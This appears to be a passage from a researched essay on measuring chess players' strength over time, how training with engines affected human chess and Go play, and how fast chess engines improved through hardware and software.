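Much of the difference between players rated 2700 and players rated 1600 is in how often they blunder. Suppose a position offers only two moves, worth +0.20 and 0.00. The model predicts that a 2700 player (fitted values s = 0.080, c = 0.513) will choose the better move 74% of the time, and a 1600 player (s = 0.168, c = 0.436) 67% of the time. But if the better move keeps the game level and the other loses two pawns, the 2700 player chooses the wrong move 6% of the time and the 1600 player 17%.

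To rate a set of games, a program searches for the s and c that best reproduce the choices in them. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (2011), added the conversion to a familiar scale. They apply the fitted s and c to one fixed collection of positions, work out the average error that such a player would make there, and calculate

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × (average error)

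The result is an intrinsic performance rating, or IPR. The expected error is 0.0572 scaled pawns a move for players rated 2700 and 0.0883 for players rated 2200. In the formula, 100 rating points correspond to about 0.0065 scaled pawns a move, and a player who always agreed with the engine would get 3571. The IPR doesn't depend on the results of the games, although the formula was derived from games played from 2006 to 2009 by players with known Elo ratings.

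### Stable ratings from the 1970s to the 2000s

If ratings had inflated, players rated 2500 in the 1970s would have played better moves than players rated 2500 thirty years later. Regan and Haworth collected games from three periods in which both players were within about 10 points of a round number, more than 6,000 games in all. These are the resulting IPRs:

| Published rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
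|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2630 | 2690 |
| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |
| 2200 | – | 2169 | 2213 |

Regan and Haworth conclude that there was little or no inflation. The rows do stay close to their published ratings, but each figure has a margin of error of 40 to 75 points either way, according to the more cautious of two estimates in Regan's *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012). There may also have been inflation followed by deflation that nearly cancelled it. All four levels with data from the 1970s were lower in the early 1990s, which would mean inflation, and five of the six levels then rose, which would mean deflation. Chance could also produce this pattern.

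Regan and colleagues add two further checks for rating inflation. They measured average error in tournaments grouped by the average rating of the field, and found that it had not tended to rise over the years. Above 2650 it had fallen since 1990. They also showed that the number of players rated above about 2200 had followed the S-shaped curve of a population approaching a limit, so growth in the number of players could explain the increase without inflation. The curve's limit was about 22,250, and the count at the time was almost 21,000. The count has since stayed near that level, but Sonas reads the same plateau as a sign of deflation, and the count alone can't show which reading is right.

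Ratings and IPRs agree closely at the very top. The world championship matches from 1972 to 2010 have a combined IPR of 2735, give or take 32 points, and the players' average rating was 2734. The forty-five players rated 2700 or more in 2011 also played moves at least as good as those of Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi in their prime. So the rise in the record rating probably reflects better chess. The speed of improvement is less certain, because the record's 97-point rise is not large compared with errors of this size. If ratings drifted up or down by 50 points over the 42 years, the true frontier rate would be 1.1 or 3.5 points a year instead of 2.3.

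### Back to the nineteenth century

Because an IPR needs only the moves, it can reach back before ratings existed. Howard Staunton, the leading English player of the 1840s, comes out at 1940 in his major matches. Adolf Anderssen played at 2004 when he won the London tournament of 1851, and the American Paul Morphy at 2344 in his 59 most important games. By these figures the best player of the 1850s would be a strong national master today. Later tournaments, with the wider ranges from Regan, look like this:

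| Event | IPR | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg 1896 | 2390 | 2323–2458 |
| Cambridge Springs 1904, top nine | 2432 | 2366–2497 |
| St Petersburg 1914, finals | 2575 | 2517–2633 |
| New York 1927 | 2579 | 2518–2639 |
| AVRO 1938 | 2605 | 2547–2663 |
| The Hague 1948 | 2510 | 2417–2602 |
| Curaçao 1962 | 2538 | 2476–2600 |
| Montreal 1979 | 2588 | 2513–2663 |
| Linares 1993 | 2522 | 2449–2595 |
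| Events averaging 2750 or more, 1996–2012 | 2742 | 2721–2762 |

From 1896 to the last row of the table, the gain is about 350 points in roughly 110 years, or 3 points a year, which is close to the rate from published records. Regan and colleagues see a steady progression, like that of sporting records, but the table shows no clear rise between 1914 and 1993, and most of the later gain falls in the last row. Some of that gain is due to selection, since the last row pools only events with very strong fields, while the older tournaments mixed the best players with weaker ones.

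Single results are even noisier, so the method needs many games to give a useful estimate of a rate of improvement. José Raúl Capablanca's IPR at New York in 1927 was 2936, and his match with Alexander Alekhine later that year was rated 2770, higher than most championship matches since. The range for Fischer's own play in the 1972 match is 2434 to 2867, which covers both an ordinary international master and a world champion. At Linares in 1994, Karpov scored 2917 and Kasparov 2481.

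### Performance by age and generation

In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used a larger set of games, over 24,000 played by world champions and their opponents from 1890 to 2014. They measured how often more than 1.6 million moves matched an engine's choices. This share of optimal moves is a cruder measure than an IPR, but they could follow the same person over a whole career and thus separate the effect of age from differences between people.

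Chess players' performance rises steeply until their early twenties, peaks at around 35 and declines after about 45, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020). The decline is probably steeper than it looks. Sunde explains in LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020) that players tend to leave tournaments once they are no longer competitive, so the players who remain in the sample from about the age of 50 are those who have declined least.

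Players born later chose the optimal move more often than earlier generations had at the same age, and they reached a high level younger. Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the shift towards younger ages to new generations learning differently, rather than to players of every age changing at once. If the same holds for the best players, their level rises mainly when younger players replace older ones, which would help to explain why it rises in steps.

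The size of the gain is disputed. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) interpret earlier results as showing that the share of optimal moves rose by over 8% between the mid-1990s and 2010. Their own study of the world's top 20 players in each year from 1985 to 2021 finds a rise of only about 2% over the same period. In Regan and Haworth's data, players rated 2700 matched the engine's first choice 56.3% of the time and players rated 2200 did so 48.3% of the time, a difference of 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points. If the two estimates are in percentage points, a rise of 2 would equal about 125 rating points and a rise of 8 would equal 500. The conversion is rough because the studies used different engines and excluded different moves, but a gain of 500 points in fifteen years is not believable for players of the same standing. Changes in who the champions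 played probably explain much of the larger figure.

Bilalić and colleagues also cover most of the years since the record was last broken. The top players' move quality levelled off in the early 2010s and dipped in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted tournaments. Carlsen himself played best around 2012 and 2013, shortly before he set the record. Deflation is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the record went unbroken, at least until 2021.

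### How far to trust the moves

A player who has memorized an opening with an engine's help gets credit for moves the engine found. Regan and Haworth leave out the first eight moves of each game, Bilalić and colleagues leave out the first ten, and Strittmatter and colleagues leave out the "book moves" that professionals know by heart, as Nautilus explains, but modern preparation often goes deeper. Regan and colleagues consider the objection that Karpov and Korchnoi would have played 50 to 100 points higher with today's databases. They answer that they rate the moves on the board, wherever the moves came from. That is a fair definition of playing strength, but it means the frontier rate includes the growth of shared knowledge as well as any growth in ability.

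More direct evidence comes from a ChessBase analysis of over 300,000 games, which plots average loss for players rated around 2600 in each stretch of five moves. Their losses shrank over the years in later parts of the game as well as in the opening, so memorization can't account for the whole improvement.

Some positions are also easier than others, so two moderate players can look excellent in a quiet game with few chances to go wrong. In the 1984 championship match, the same two players had a combined IPR of 2588 in the first nine games and 3002 in games 10 to 29, higher than any human rating ever. Using one fixed set of positions for the conversion removes part of this problem, but s and c still come from the games actually played, so a change of style across a whole period could look like a change in skill. The model also gives players no credit for setting difficult problems. *Game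 Intelligence* (2023) similarly criticizes engine-based measures in general for assuming that both sides will continue to play like the engine. A move that loses a fifth of a pawn against perfect defence may be the best practical choice against a tired human.

The weakest point in the early studies is the engine. Regan and Haworth wanted one far stronger than the players, but they limited Rybka 3 to a fairly shallow search so that it could get through so many positions. They estimated its strength at that setting at 2650 to 2700, below the players in the top row of their table. It could still catch blunders, but it must sometimes have marked a strong grandmaster's better move as a small mistake. The estimates also shift when the analysis changes. The IPR for The Hague in 1948 was 2639 in the 2011 paper and 2510 a year later. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16, which is rated above 3550,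 so their engine was stronger than the players. They also found that the top players improved up to the early 2010s, which suggests that Rybka's limits did not create the trend.

### Squaring stable ratings with later deflation

Regan and Haworth found stable ratings, while Sonas, a little over a decade later, found deflation. Both can be right, because the last games in the earlier study date from 2009, and in Sonas's data overrated and underrated newcomers still roughly cancelled out between 2010 and 2013. Deflation was also worst below 2000, where Regan and Haworth had games from only one period and so couldn't compare play over time.

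The two accounts overlap a little. ChessBase found that errors at every rating level, including around 2600, did not change significantly from 1993 to 2004 but were smaller after that, once FIDE had lowered the rating floor to 1600. The last column of Regan and Haworth's table also shows smaller errors at five of the six levels, all except 2600. A drift that had only just begun by 2006 would be hard to see with margins of error this wide.

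Regan's later notes give the clearest evidence on the lower ratings. He measures move quality by how often a player chose one of the engine's top three moves without losing more than half a pawn. If the rating scale is even, move quality should rise in a straight line with rating. But in games from 2010 to 2019, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+* shows a kink close to 2000, below which players were better than their ratings implied. FIDE's correction of March 2024 makes the line almost exactly straight. Sonas had derived that correction from results and Regan tested it on moves, so the two methods support each other.

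In games from the second half of 2024, after the correction, one measure of move quality had a straight-line relationship with rating, but another curved among the lowest-rated players, possibly because the correction had raised their ratings too much. By January 2025 both relationships were straight. According to the notes, the correction is sound, except that the rating floor of 1400 is too high for some of the players on the list.

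A straight line shows that the gaps between ratings are even, but the whole scale could still have shifted up or down. Checking for a shift would require repeating Regan and Haworth's 2011 comparison with recent games and a stronger engine. Until then, the best estimate is that the top chess players improved by 2 or 3 points a year up to 2014 and have not clearly improved since.

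## How much training with machines has raised human play

Chess players have practised against computers since the 1980s, and Go professionals have had programs stronger than themselves since about 2017, so some of the human improvement comes from machine improvement. If people could learn everything an engine finds, the best humans would improve about as fast as the best engines. The evidence that they learn a useful part of it is strongest in Go and surprisingly weak among top chess players.

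### What players take from an engine

Chess players use engines most directly to prepare openings. Before a game, a player looks up what the opponent usually plays, has the engine search the resulting positions and memorizes its replies. This works only if the player trusts the engine. According to Ben-Moshe and Genesove, players sometimes doubted engine evaluations in closed positions, where plans unfold slowly, until Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. After that, they could take the recommended move as the best one and spend their time working out why.

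Engines also check games that players have already finished. The free chess site Lichess shows how much each move gave away and what the best move would have been. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 Lichess players through up to 50 games each against bots. The players had 15% of these games checked, including 21% of their wins and 11% of their losses. Keen players check more games and would probably improve anyway, so Riedl and Bogert corrected for motivation and found that the average effect of checking games was zero. Without this correction, players who had checked their losses went on to play better, and those who had checked their wins went on to play worse.

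This estimate of zero is weak evidence against training with engines in general. Players took an average of 53 days to play their 50 games, which is a short time to improve at chess. The correction also depends partly on whether a player had used the feature before, which is surely related to motivation.

Playing against engines can also improve human play, though perhaps only for players weaker than the engine. Bilalić and colleagues describe a comparison of West German players, who had steady access to chess computers in the 1980s, with Soviet players, who did not. The West Germans improved more, but the computers helped only players weaker than the machines available at the time.

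Finally, players can get new ideas from engines. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, often gave up pieces to make its remaining pieces more active in the long term. In June 2019 Magnus Carlsen called it his hero and said that his own style had become very different. Such ideas are hard to use without an engine's ability to calculate. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) points out that an engine's evaluation assumes a precise sequence of best moves, which people often can't find. A position that an engine rates as winning may therefore give a club player little practical advantage.

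### The rise in draws after 2020

Draws are more common between stronger players, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove found more of them after the pandemic, although ratings had hardly changed. From 3.9 million classical chess games between players rated at least 1500, they compared those played from March 2015 to February 2020 with those played from September 2021 to November 2023. With ratings held constant, the chance of a draw rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points, while White's chance of winning fell by 1.7 points and Black's by 2.5.

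Ben-Moshe and Genesove then worked out how strong the later players would have had to be, on the earlier scale, to draw this often. For each period they fitted a smooth surface that gives the probability of a draw, P, for any average rating A and any rating difference D. Suppose that a later rating R corresponds to an earlier rating f(R) = a + bR. A later game at (A, D) should then resemble an earlier game at (a + bA, bD), because a cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. They chose the a and b that minimize

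Σ w(A, D) × [P_later(A, D) − P_earlier(a + bA, bD)]²

where w is the number of later games at each point and the average ratings run from 1700 to 2300. The result was

f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R

For a rating of 2000, this gives 559.9 + 1,584, or about 2144.

The estimated gain is this large because draws between equal players became more common. Two players rated 2000 drew about 30% of their games before the pandemic and 35% after it, a rate previously seen between players rated about 2200. Fitting only games between equal players gives a gain of 179 points. The full fit also includes games between unequal players, which lowers the estimate to 144 points.

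The formula gives larger gains to weaker players, with 206 points at a rating of 1700 and 82 at 2300. It removes 94% of the squared difference between the two draw surfaces. Although Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted it only to draws, it also removes 93% of the difference for White's wins and 94% for Black's. The results associated with a given rating therefore did change, and the formula summarizes that change well but doesn't identify its cause.

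### Whether engines caused it

The case that engines raised the draw rate rests on timing. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version with a neural network and was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor. The draw rate reached a new high that November, and in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 it was higher than in any month before the pandemic. But Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no data on moves, openings or the use of engines, and tournament chess was just restarting after an interruption that changed many other things.

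Earlier engine improvements also weaken the case for a simple link between engine strength and draw rates. Stockfish's developers reported a total gain of about 145 points from versions 9, 10 and 11, released between February 2018 and January 2020. Yet before the pandemic, the draw rate at given ratings rose by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. If engines caused the later jump, players' new trust in them must have mattered more than the added strength.

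Ben-Moshe and Genesove consider four other explanations. Players might have been rusty or cautious when they returned, but that effect should have faded, and the draw rate was still high in late 2023. They found no rule change that could explain the rise, and the special formats adopted by some elite events were meant to reduce draws. A different mix of players can't explain most of it, because the draw rate also rose by about four points between the same two players with the same colours, though they concede that the players who met again may not be typical. They can't rule out the fourth, a lasting change in behaviour unrelated to engines. For example, months of online chess might have changed players' openings or their willingness to take risks.

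Underrated juniors would push in the same direction, but they are not among the four. Many young players kept improving during the pandemic while their ratings didn't change. When tournaments resumed, players at a given rating were therefore stronger than before, especially in the lower half of the list, and f(R) is likewise larger at lower ratings. Ben-Moshe and Genesove mention deflation only in a footnote, where they note that FIDE's correction of March 2024 was similar in direction but addressed a different matter. That correction added 120 points at 1700, where f(R) adds 206, and none at 2000, where f(R) adds 144.

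Favourites' results suggest that rating deflation played some part. At an average rating of 2000, favourites rated 200 points above their opponents scored 70.3% before the pandemic and 67.4% after it, as we would expect if more of the opponents were underrated.

The repeated pairings are the best evidence that juniors do not explain all of the change. In those games draws became more common, but favourites scored almost as well as before. Underrated juniors would normally have lowered the favourites' scores. But two juniors who had both grown stronger could have drawn more often without changing the average score, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not separate players by age. Repeating the comparison with adults only would help to show how much juniors matter. For now, the 144 points include everything that made players rated 2000 stronger than before, and the engines' share may be much smaller.

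### Two periods of improvement among the elite, or none

In the conference abstract *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) directly judged 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and reported two periods of substantial improvement. The first came in the late 1990s with personal computers and the internet, and the second in the late 2010s with neural-network engines. Younger top players gained more from the first, and adults gained more from the second.

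Bilalić and colleagues published the full study later that year. It covers 11.6 million decisions and does not support the two periods, although its introduction still mentions them. It follows each year's top 20 players overall, the top 20 aged under 20 and the top 20 over 65. To look for sudden changes, the researchers fitted models with and without jumps, let the date of a jump differ between the groups, and kept the model that best predicted data not used to fit it. The overall top 20 showed no significant jump in accuracy. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999. The seniors began to improve in the mid-2010s, before the neural engines arrived, and their improvement may only reflect the larger number of games available by then.

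The jump among juniors fits the fall in the record age for becoming a grandmaster. Bobby Fischer set the record at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and it stood until Judit Polgár beat it by two months in 1991. By 2002 it was down to 12 years and 7 months. But the internet brought young players game collections and strong opponents as well as engines, so engines may explain only part of the improvement.

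The link between engines and the top 20 players is even looser. The players' accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the rating of the best engine available each year, but any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated. When neural engines arrived, the top players' move quality was flat or falling. Carlsen went 125 games without losing between 2018 and 2020, but his style had changed more than his accuracy, and his moves were slightly less accurate than in 2012 and 2013.

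Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the new engines came too late to matter much. The older engines had been stronger than any human since the mid-2000s, so the best players could already learn from them. An even stronger engine may add little if players can't understand most of what the older ones do.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players got strong programs later. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and free engines built on similar methods followed in 2017. Within about a year, professionals went from having no program worth learning from to having several stronger than themselves.

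Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a free engine far stronger than any human, chose its own move in every position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The measure of move quality is

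quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move leaves a 52% chance of winning and the player's leaves 49%, the player's move scores 97.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scores 50. As the archive of past games grows, the first new sequence should come later, and before 2016 it did.

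Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the new programs arrived. Ordinary moves improved by 0.60 percentage points and novel moves by 1.11. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones, and that gap shrank to 0.09. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

An improvement of 0.6 percentage points a move adds up to about 18 percentage points over the first 60 moves, of which each player makes 30. Against an opponent who had not improved, this would raise a player's chance of winning from 50% to 68%, which corresponds to about 130 rating points. This conversion is rough and probably overstates the gain from these 60 moves, because KataGo's estimates assume much stronger play in the rest of the game, and a person is more likely to waste an early advantage.

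Players may have achieved some of the gain by memorizing moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by excluding the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to opponents who had just strayed from the engine's choice improved too. These tests show that players did more than memorize whole openings. They are weaker evidence against memorized local patterns, because the same sequence in one corner can occur in thousands of different games, and a player may also have learned the engine's second choice.

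The timing within those two years suggests that players needed the engine itself as well as its games to improve. In research that Bilalić and colleagues summarize, move quality stayed level until a free engine came out in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) similarly finds that seeing a program's moves did little to improve human decisions, but seeing the reasoning behind them seemed to help.

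The closest thing to an experiment comes from South Korea, where some professional Go players had no access to the new engines during their military service. According to Bilalić and colleagues, those players did not improve significantly, but their peers with access did. The players in the military presumably also had less time for Go, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the engines. Even so, together with the sudden improvement in Go play after 66 years of little change, it is much stronger evidence than the chess data that training with engines raised human play.

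### Newer evidence on style

Players can become more like engines without playing better. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, then added stones at random and recorded which areas' predictions changed together. They call this dependence tension. When it is high, one move can affect several fights at once.

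Tension stayed fairly level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its earlier level. It falls as amateurs get stronger, so better play in general can't explain the rise among professionals. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from machines and link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone. The link to AlphaGo is plausible, but the programs of 2008 were far weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them, so some of the change in style was probably under way before machines had much influence.

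Openings also changed quickly after AlphaGo and then settled, according to earlier research that Cerioli and colleagues cite. This fits the levelling off in move quality. Within a few years, players seem to have learned what they could use.

Which players gain most may depend on the level of play. On Lichess, stronger players improved more for each game they checked, although that figure does not correct for motivation. By contrast, *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* finds that among professionals at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, engines narrowed the gap in results between more and less gifted players of the same age.

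### Human gains beside machine gains

Machines improved much more than the people who trained with them over the same years. In chess, the versions of Stockfish released between February 2018 and June 2023 gained about 400 rating points. That total combines the developers' figures with an estimate of 130 points for version 12 from news reports at the time, and it leaves out version 14, for which the developers gave no figure. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate that players rated 2000 gained 144 points over roughly the same period, perhaps only partly because of engines. Points from games between engines are not equivalent to points from games between people, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap between machines and people clearly grew.

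Among top players, Garry Kasparov was rated 2720 in 1985 and Carlsen reached 2872 in 2013, a gain of 152 points in 28 years. On the Swedish rating list that Bilalić and colleagues use, the best publicly available engine rose from 2712 in 2002 to 2872 in 2006. If the two lists are comparable, the engines gained about 40 points a year and the humans about 5. Even if engines had caused the whole human gain, they would have raised the best players' ratings only about an eighth as fast as their own ratings rose.

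The contrast is greater in Go, where people had more left to learn. Bilalić and colleagues cite ratings of about 2000 for Crazy Stone, almost 4000 for the best human and above 5000 for AlphaZero, so machines gained roughly 3,000 points in about a decade. If professionals' better opening play was worth 130 points, it closed about an eighth of the gap between the best human and AlphaZero.

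## How fast chess engines have improved, and why

The best chess engines gained a little over 40 rating points a year between 1957, when they played like beginners, and 2006, when their ratings passed those of every human player. Computers became much faster over the same period, and programmers learned to make better use of them. How much each contributed depends partly on the level of play at which we measure it.

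### From beginner to champion

Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe in 1957, was probably the first to play complete games of chess. The rating usually given for it, about 800, is typical of a human beginner and comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, could not find Moravec's source for its report *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Another chart, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950.

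*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the best programs had reached a rating of 2000, the level of a strong club player, by about 1980. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, though six games are too few to show which was stronger. In 2006 Rybka 1.2, an engine for ordinary PCs, was rated 2902 by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays engines against one another on standard hardware. The highest rating a human had reached by then was Kasparov's 2851, and Carlsen's later record of 2882 is also lower than Rybka's rating.

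The crossing time for chess, from the bottom of the human range to the top, was therefore about 49 years. The average rate was

(2902 − 800) / 49 = 42.9 points a year

The starting figure is doubtful, but if Bernstein's program really played at 1000, the average falls only to 39. If the crossing ended with Deep Blue's win, it took 40 years instead of 49.

Other estimates are similar. Grace finds about 50 points a year over the four decades to 2013, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) finds 37.6 a year from 1957 to 2019. The record human rating rose by 2.3 points a year between 1972 and 2014, although a point on an engine list may not represent the same difference in skill as a point on a human list.

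The rate of improvement also depends on which machines we compare. The Swedish list began in 1984 with a home chess computer, the Novag Super Constellation, rated 1631. That rating comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), by a researcher who posts as hippke. By 1980, the best programs had already reached about 2000 on larger computers. Ratings rose 58 points a year from the Novag to Rybka, compared with 35 a year from the best programs of 1980 to Rybka. The first rate is higher because home computers were catching up with large ones while both improved.

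### Whether the pace has slowed

The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or 47 points a year. In May 2023 the neural-network engine Lc0 became the first to pass 3600, with a rating of 3610, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The top rating had therefore risen only 18 points a year since July 2020, although Lc0 had played just 297 games and its rating could easily be 20 points out.

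Stockfish's developers rate version 14 of the free engine, released in July 2021, at least 400 points above version 7, a top engine of 2016. That is about 80 points a year, but much of the gain came in one burst.

Until 2020 Stockfish judged positions by rules that programmers had written. Version 12 added a small neural network, trained on millions of positions that an engine had evaluated. Stockfish has to redo only part of the network's calculation after a typical move, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network alone was worth 93 rating points in 60,000 short games. In a test that a user posted in the forum thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* (2020), the new version was 130 points stronger overall than version 11, with 20,008 wins, 2,129 losses and 27,725 draws.

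*Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's test results, includes a tournament among versions 7 through 15 at the same time limit. Version 11 finished 231 points above version 7, after about four years of development. Version 14 finished 322 points above version 11, after another 18 months.

Later gains have been smaller:

| Version | Release | Developers' estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
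| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 points over version 15 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 points over version 16 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 points over version 17 |
| Stockfish 19 | 2026 | up to 44 points over version 18 |

The last three versions added at most 136 points in total in under three and a half years, or about 40 a year. That is half the pace of 2016 to 2021. It is close to the long-run average, but that average includes gains from faster hardware and these figures do not.

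The developers write "up to" because the same improvement can produce very different rating gaps. In games with a minute for each player plus a small increment, Stockfish 17 beat version 14 by 164 points from lopsided openings, but by only 72 from more balanced ones. The engines play each opening twice, once with each colour. From the balanced openings, 62% of these pairs ended level, compared with 15% from the lopsided ones. When both engines can hold most balanced positions, the better one has few chances to win, so some of its improvement doesn't show up in its rating.

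The testers also measured progress in time instead of rating points, by giving version 14 more and more time until it held version 17 to an even score. Version 14 needed about 6 times as long when version 17 had ten seconds a game, and 16 times as long when version 17 had a minute. The two versions came out 38 months apart, so in the longer games the time needed for a given standard of play halved about every nine or ten months. Although engines are gaining rating points more slowly than they did around 2020, their software is still becoming much more efficient.

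### Why steady gains need exponential growth

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions that result. Each further move by one side adds a level to the search, and each level multiplies the number of positions. With ten moves to consider every time, four levels make 10,000 positions and six levels make a million. In general, if an engine considers b moves at each level, a search of d levels takes about

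N = b^d

positions. The depth it can reach is then log N / log b. Doubling the computer's speed doubles N, but adds only a fixed amount to the depth.

The value of b is well below the number of legal moves, because an engine can drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. The computer-chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated, as Grace reports, that an engine needed six times the speed to search one level deeper. If each level is worth 200 rating points, the rating is

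R = R₀ + 200 × (log N / log 6)

where R₀ is a constant. Doubling the speed then adds 77 points, and a tenfold increase adds 257, however fast the computer was to begin with. Steady progress in rating points therefore requires computing power to grow exponentially. It did: Thompson and colleagues find that the computing power chess programs used grew by 38% a year, or about 25-fold per decade.

The figure of 200 points comes from Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the 2022 study), who built a chess machine called Belle in the 1970s. He played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in how many levels they searched. The three-level version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-level version, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 rating points. The four-level version scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-level version, a gap of about 170. Matches this short give only rough values.

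According to Grace, each extra level of search added around 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Above 2000 and past seven levels, the gain per level shrank, and Newborn found a similar decline in a later study. The formula therefore overrates strong engines. A deeper search helps only when it changes the move, which happens less often the better an engine already plays.

Better software can also lower b. From the starting position, Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to reach a depth of 30, and Stockfish 17 examined 6.3 million. The effective b fell only from 1.89 to 1.69, but over 30 levels that cuts the number of positions by 97%. The reduction comes partly from Stockfish 17 skipping more moves, so a depth of 30 is not quite the same search in both versions.

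### Estimates from the historical record

Grace attributes about half of all progress in chess engines to hardware, but describes the evidence as very noisy. Some of it compares engines of different ages on equal hardware. On one list, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of early 2006, was 256 points below the best engine of 2013 with the same number of processors, so software alone had added about 37 points a year. Levy and Newborn had tried to confirm that each extra level of search adds 200 points by showing that the best programs gained that much for every level that faster hardware allowed between 1978 and 1989. Grace finds this hard to believe because it would leave almost no room for better software in those eleven years.

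Thompson and colleagues attribute a much larger share of the improvement to hardware. Among the 31 chess programs they compared, those with ten times the computing power were rated 242 points higher on average. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. At 38% annual growth in computing power, 242 points per tenfold increase comes to 34 points a year, about nine tenths of the total progress they measured.

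This method can't separate the effect of faster computers from the effect of better software, because both improved during the same decades. A later program usually had both, so a simple comparison attributes their combined effect to computing power. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they count the software changes needed to exploit a faster computer as part of computing power's contribution. They also argue, correctly, that engineers' own experiments had already established that more computing power improves performance, but this doesn't settle how large the effect was.

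A stricter test in their appendix compares changes from one program to the next instead of overall levels. The effect of a tenfold increase in computing power falls to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 200 points. Changes in computing power explain only 3% of the variation in this test. The test is probably too strict, because programmers may need years to take full advantage of new hardware, but it shows that the 88% figure is weak evidence about causes.

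### The Swedish list in 2008

Even a carefully kept rating list can mix gains from hardware with gains from software. In 2008 the Swedish association began testing engines on a new computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. The average program on the list gained 120 points. At the same time, a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead from Rybka 2.3.1.

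*Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, finds that the top rating on this list rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018, except for one jump worth about four years of normal progress. The jump came with both a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, and a new computer, and their effects can't be separated from this list alone. Grace therefore checked two other lists that had kept the same hardware. Both also jumped when Deep Rybka 3 arrived, but by roughly 120 points less, so the engine and the computer both contributed.

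The details are consistent with hardware helping strong engines less. Grace estimates that the 64-bit system added about 30 points and each doubling of processors added 30 to 60. That leaves at most 30 points for the doubled speed, well below the 77 that the formula based on Belle would give.

The same problem continues on more recent lists. In May 2023 the Swedish association rated one version of the engine Arasan at 3524 on its newer computer and 3439 on its older one. A graph that joined one engine's rating on the older computer to another's rating on the newer one would overstate the progress in software by 85 points. On another list, the top engines all lost about 200 points at once in 2012, which Grace attributes to a change in the rating method.

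### New engines on old machines

Deep Blue could search 200 million positions a second. On the best hardware available in 2026, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million, only about two and a half times as many. An ordinary PC running Stockfish is far slower than that but still plays far better than Deep Blue did. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on a four-core PC, could score evenly against the human world champion even if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time.

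To measure software progress, hippke slowed down a modern engine until it played like an old one, first in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). A "hardware overhang" is computing power that better software could have used but existing software wasted. Over 10,000 matches, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, from 2016, could examine, and played it against slower versions of itself and against older engines. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level of 2850 at a speed equal to that of a 486 PC from 1994, so a desktop computer running it could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

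A year later hippke repeated the work, this time directly measuring how many positions Stockfish examined on old processors. The new estimate was that Stockfish 8 needed a typical 1997 PC to reach Kasparov's level. The PC engines of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software could have brought it to PCs about ten years earlier.

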